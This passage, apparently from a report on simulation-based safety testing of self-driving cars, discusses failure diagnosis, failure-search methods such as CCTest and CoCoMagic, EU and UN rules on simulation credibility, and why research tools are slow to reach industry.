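Some research tools, such as Scenic and VerifAI, are still maintained years after their first papers. ARCH-COMP keeps its models and validation results in a public repository, so a researcher can check an old counterexample even if the tool that found it no longer runs. Maintenance still needs steady money, though, and most research grants end. A company can avoid the old code by rewriting a short algorithm from the paper, but it then has to maintain the new code.

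### Failures without causes or priorities

After a failure is found, engineers still have to reproduce it and find its cause. One expert in the nine-company study described critical failures that appear only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. Investigating them can involve the test team, the owners of the affected system and outside suppliers. The participants knew of no general solution. A tool that reports thousands of unexplained failures could add to the backlog of failures to investigate.

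The failures these algorithms find may also be unrealistic. The carmaker's engineers found the scenarios from one reinforcement-learning method hard to interpret and doubted that all of them could happen. They had similar doubts about a method that changes individual pixels in camera images, since a real camera might never record such an image.

The way research papers measure effectiveness gives tool makers little reason to fix this. Araujo and colleagues found that most papers that measure effectiveness at all use generic measures, such as the number of failures. By that measure, an algorithm that finds 4,000 variants of one fault scores higher than one that finds four different faults, even though an engineer would prefer the second result.

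Two of the methods shown to the carmaker produce more useful results. *Critical-configuration testing* (CCTest) calculates the hardest situation that a car could still handle. For example, a car that travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 meters to stop, ignoring reaction time. If an obstacle appears 24 meters ahead, braking can't prevent the collision, so engineers learn little about the software from the crash. If the obstacle appears 26 meters ahead and the car still hits it, the software braked too late or too weakly. The engineers considered the method highly valuable because differences between systems are clearest near this limit.

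CoCoMagic compares two versions of the same driving system. It searches for situations where they differ most in how badly they break a rule about expected behavior, then produces readable rules that describe when this happens. A team preparing an update would get a short list of what has become worse. Both methods help an engineer decide which failures to look at first, though neither identifies the faulty line of code.

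Priorities also differ between companies in ways that researchers can't easily predict. The engineers had little interest in a method that finds deadlocks, in which several self-driving cars wait for one another forever. They found a method that prints adversarial patterns on a pedestrian's shirt highly relevant, though it sounds more academic. They had already seen clothing colors make a system miss pedestrians partly or completely.

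### What regulators ask of simulation

A manufacturer that wants to use simulation results for approval has to show that the simulation deserves trust. In the EU, the rules for this are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current version dates from March 24, 2026. Its *credibility assessment* looks at five properties of the simulation software:

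- capability: what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how closely it reproduces measured data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: what training its users need, and how well the manufacturer manages its use
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits this driving system and the conditions in which the system will operate

The manufacturer has to record software versions and the origin of its data, check the code for numerical errors, identify the parameters that most affect the results, and compare simulated tests with physical ones. This work differs from tool qualification, which assesses whether a tool could introduce or miss an error. For example, a simulator can run as its developers intended but still model a wet road badly.

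The UN rules adopted on June 24, 2026 also require credible virtual tests. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation for countries, such as the United States, that don't use the UN approval system. UN News reports that manufacturers must validate a driving system through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system.

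Sources disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. January is consistent with the usual gap of at least six months between the adoption of UN Regulations and their taking effect. The details of what counts as good evidence were also unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the draft guidance for manufacturers and authorities needed restructuring before a UN working group discussed it in September.

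No search tool assesses the credibility of the simulator it uses, and S-TaLiRo, VerifAI and the AST Toolbox all take the simulator as given. Foretify covers part of the record-keeping for such an assessment, and Applied Intuition publishes no values for its measures of Neural Sim's realism. Even if it did, a vendor couldn't complete the assessment for its customers, because whether a simulator is fit for purpose depends on each customer's vehicle and operating conditions.

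Physical tests can reveal large errors in simulation. In the track experiment with Scenic and Apollo, the car once came almost 4 meters closer to the pedestrian than it did in simulation. With an error of that size, an assessor could hardly accept a simulated clearance of 3 meters as proof of safety.

Search tools could also help assess whether a simulated pass can be trusted, although their developers rarely present them this way. Suppose a car brakes from 20 meters per second for an obstacle 27 meters ahead. If the friction coefficient of the road is 0.8, the car stops in about 25.5 meters and passes the test. At 0.7, it needs about 29 meters and crashes. If the manufacturer knows the friction coefficient only to within 0.1, the simulated pass is weak evidence that the real car would stop in time. A falsification tool can look for such cases by treating the simulator's uncertain settings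 as disturbances. The results would show which simulated passes depend on a value that nobody has measured precisely enough.

### Methods that reached industry

One of the 17 papers estimates failure probability with subset simulation, a close relative of multilevel splitting. The carmaker's engineers said they already use similar techniques in their scenario testing, which is the best evidence that research algorithms can become usable tools. Their main difficulty, as in the research, is the number of parameters.

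In aviation, researchers have applied adaptive stress testing to prototypes of ACAS X and to a commercial flight-management system, VerifAI to a Boeing taxiing system, and Bayesian safety validation to Xwing's runway detector. In road transport, Warner and colleagues tested a commercial truck. These cases show that the methods can handle industrial software, but not that the companies kept using them. In most cases, the method's developers also connected it to the system being tested, and an ordinary customer can't count on that help.

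The evidence for Toyota is thinner. Georgios Fainekos, one of the original developers of the falsification tool S-TaLiRo and a coauthor of the 2026 competition report by Khandait and colleagues, now works at Toyota's North American research division, but that doesn't show that Toyota's engineers use S-TaLiRo to test production cars.

Some people in the field argue that the gap is smaller than it looks because companies build these tools themselves and keep them private. Some evidence supports this. The carmaker's use of subset simulation became public only because researchers asked. The 2025 developer survey lists custom tools. An expert in the nine-company study said that developers of driving systems rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. Waymo's apparent purchase of Trustworthy AI would also have brought a published method in-house.

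The argument is hard to test because there is little public information about private tools. The comments from the carmaker's engineers also count against its stronger versions. Their company has long experience in driving systems, yet they couldn't freely modify many of their own scenarios. In that respect at least, their in-house tools let them do less than a university group can do with CARLA.

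### Technical problems and incentives

Diagnosis and tuning are mainly technical problems. No one has a general method for tracing a rare failure to its cause or for choosing the right parameters when there are dozens, and a larger budget would not immediately produce either. Writing requirements is partly solved, because engineers can use tables and monitors instead of writing the logic themselves, but people will still have to decide what the system should do.

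Connecting a tool to a simulator takes time and skill but no new ideas, so it depends on someone paying for the work. Maintenance depends almost entirely on incentives. In the aviation cases, someone had a reason to pay. Xwing, for example, funded the runway research while it was seeking certification. But successful projects are more likely to be published, so these cases can't show how often funded attempts fail.

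Incentives also affect which technical problems researchers choose. Researchers have an obvious result to report if their method finds more failures than earlier ones, but not if they study when to stop testing. This may be one reason why the carmaker's engineers got sixteen papers on finding failures and one on when to stop. New regulation could shift some of this effort toward showing that simulations are credible, because manufacturers now need that evidence and may pay for tools that produce it. The published requirements create less demand for better failure search, because a manufacturer that searches harder also finds more problems it has to fix or explain.

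The engineers at the carmaker asked for a common framework to compare methods, and experts in the nine-company study wanted shared benchmarks that don't reveal proprietary systems. ARCH-COMP provides something similar for control models. A version for complete driving systems would need a modern driving program, a simulator and a set of known faults, all available for anyone to use. All carmakers would benefit, but none has much reason to pay for it alone.
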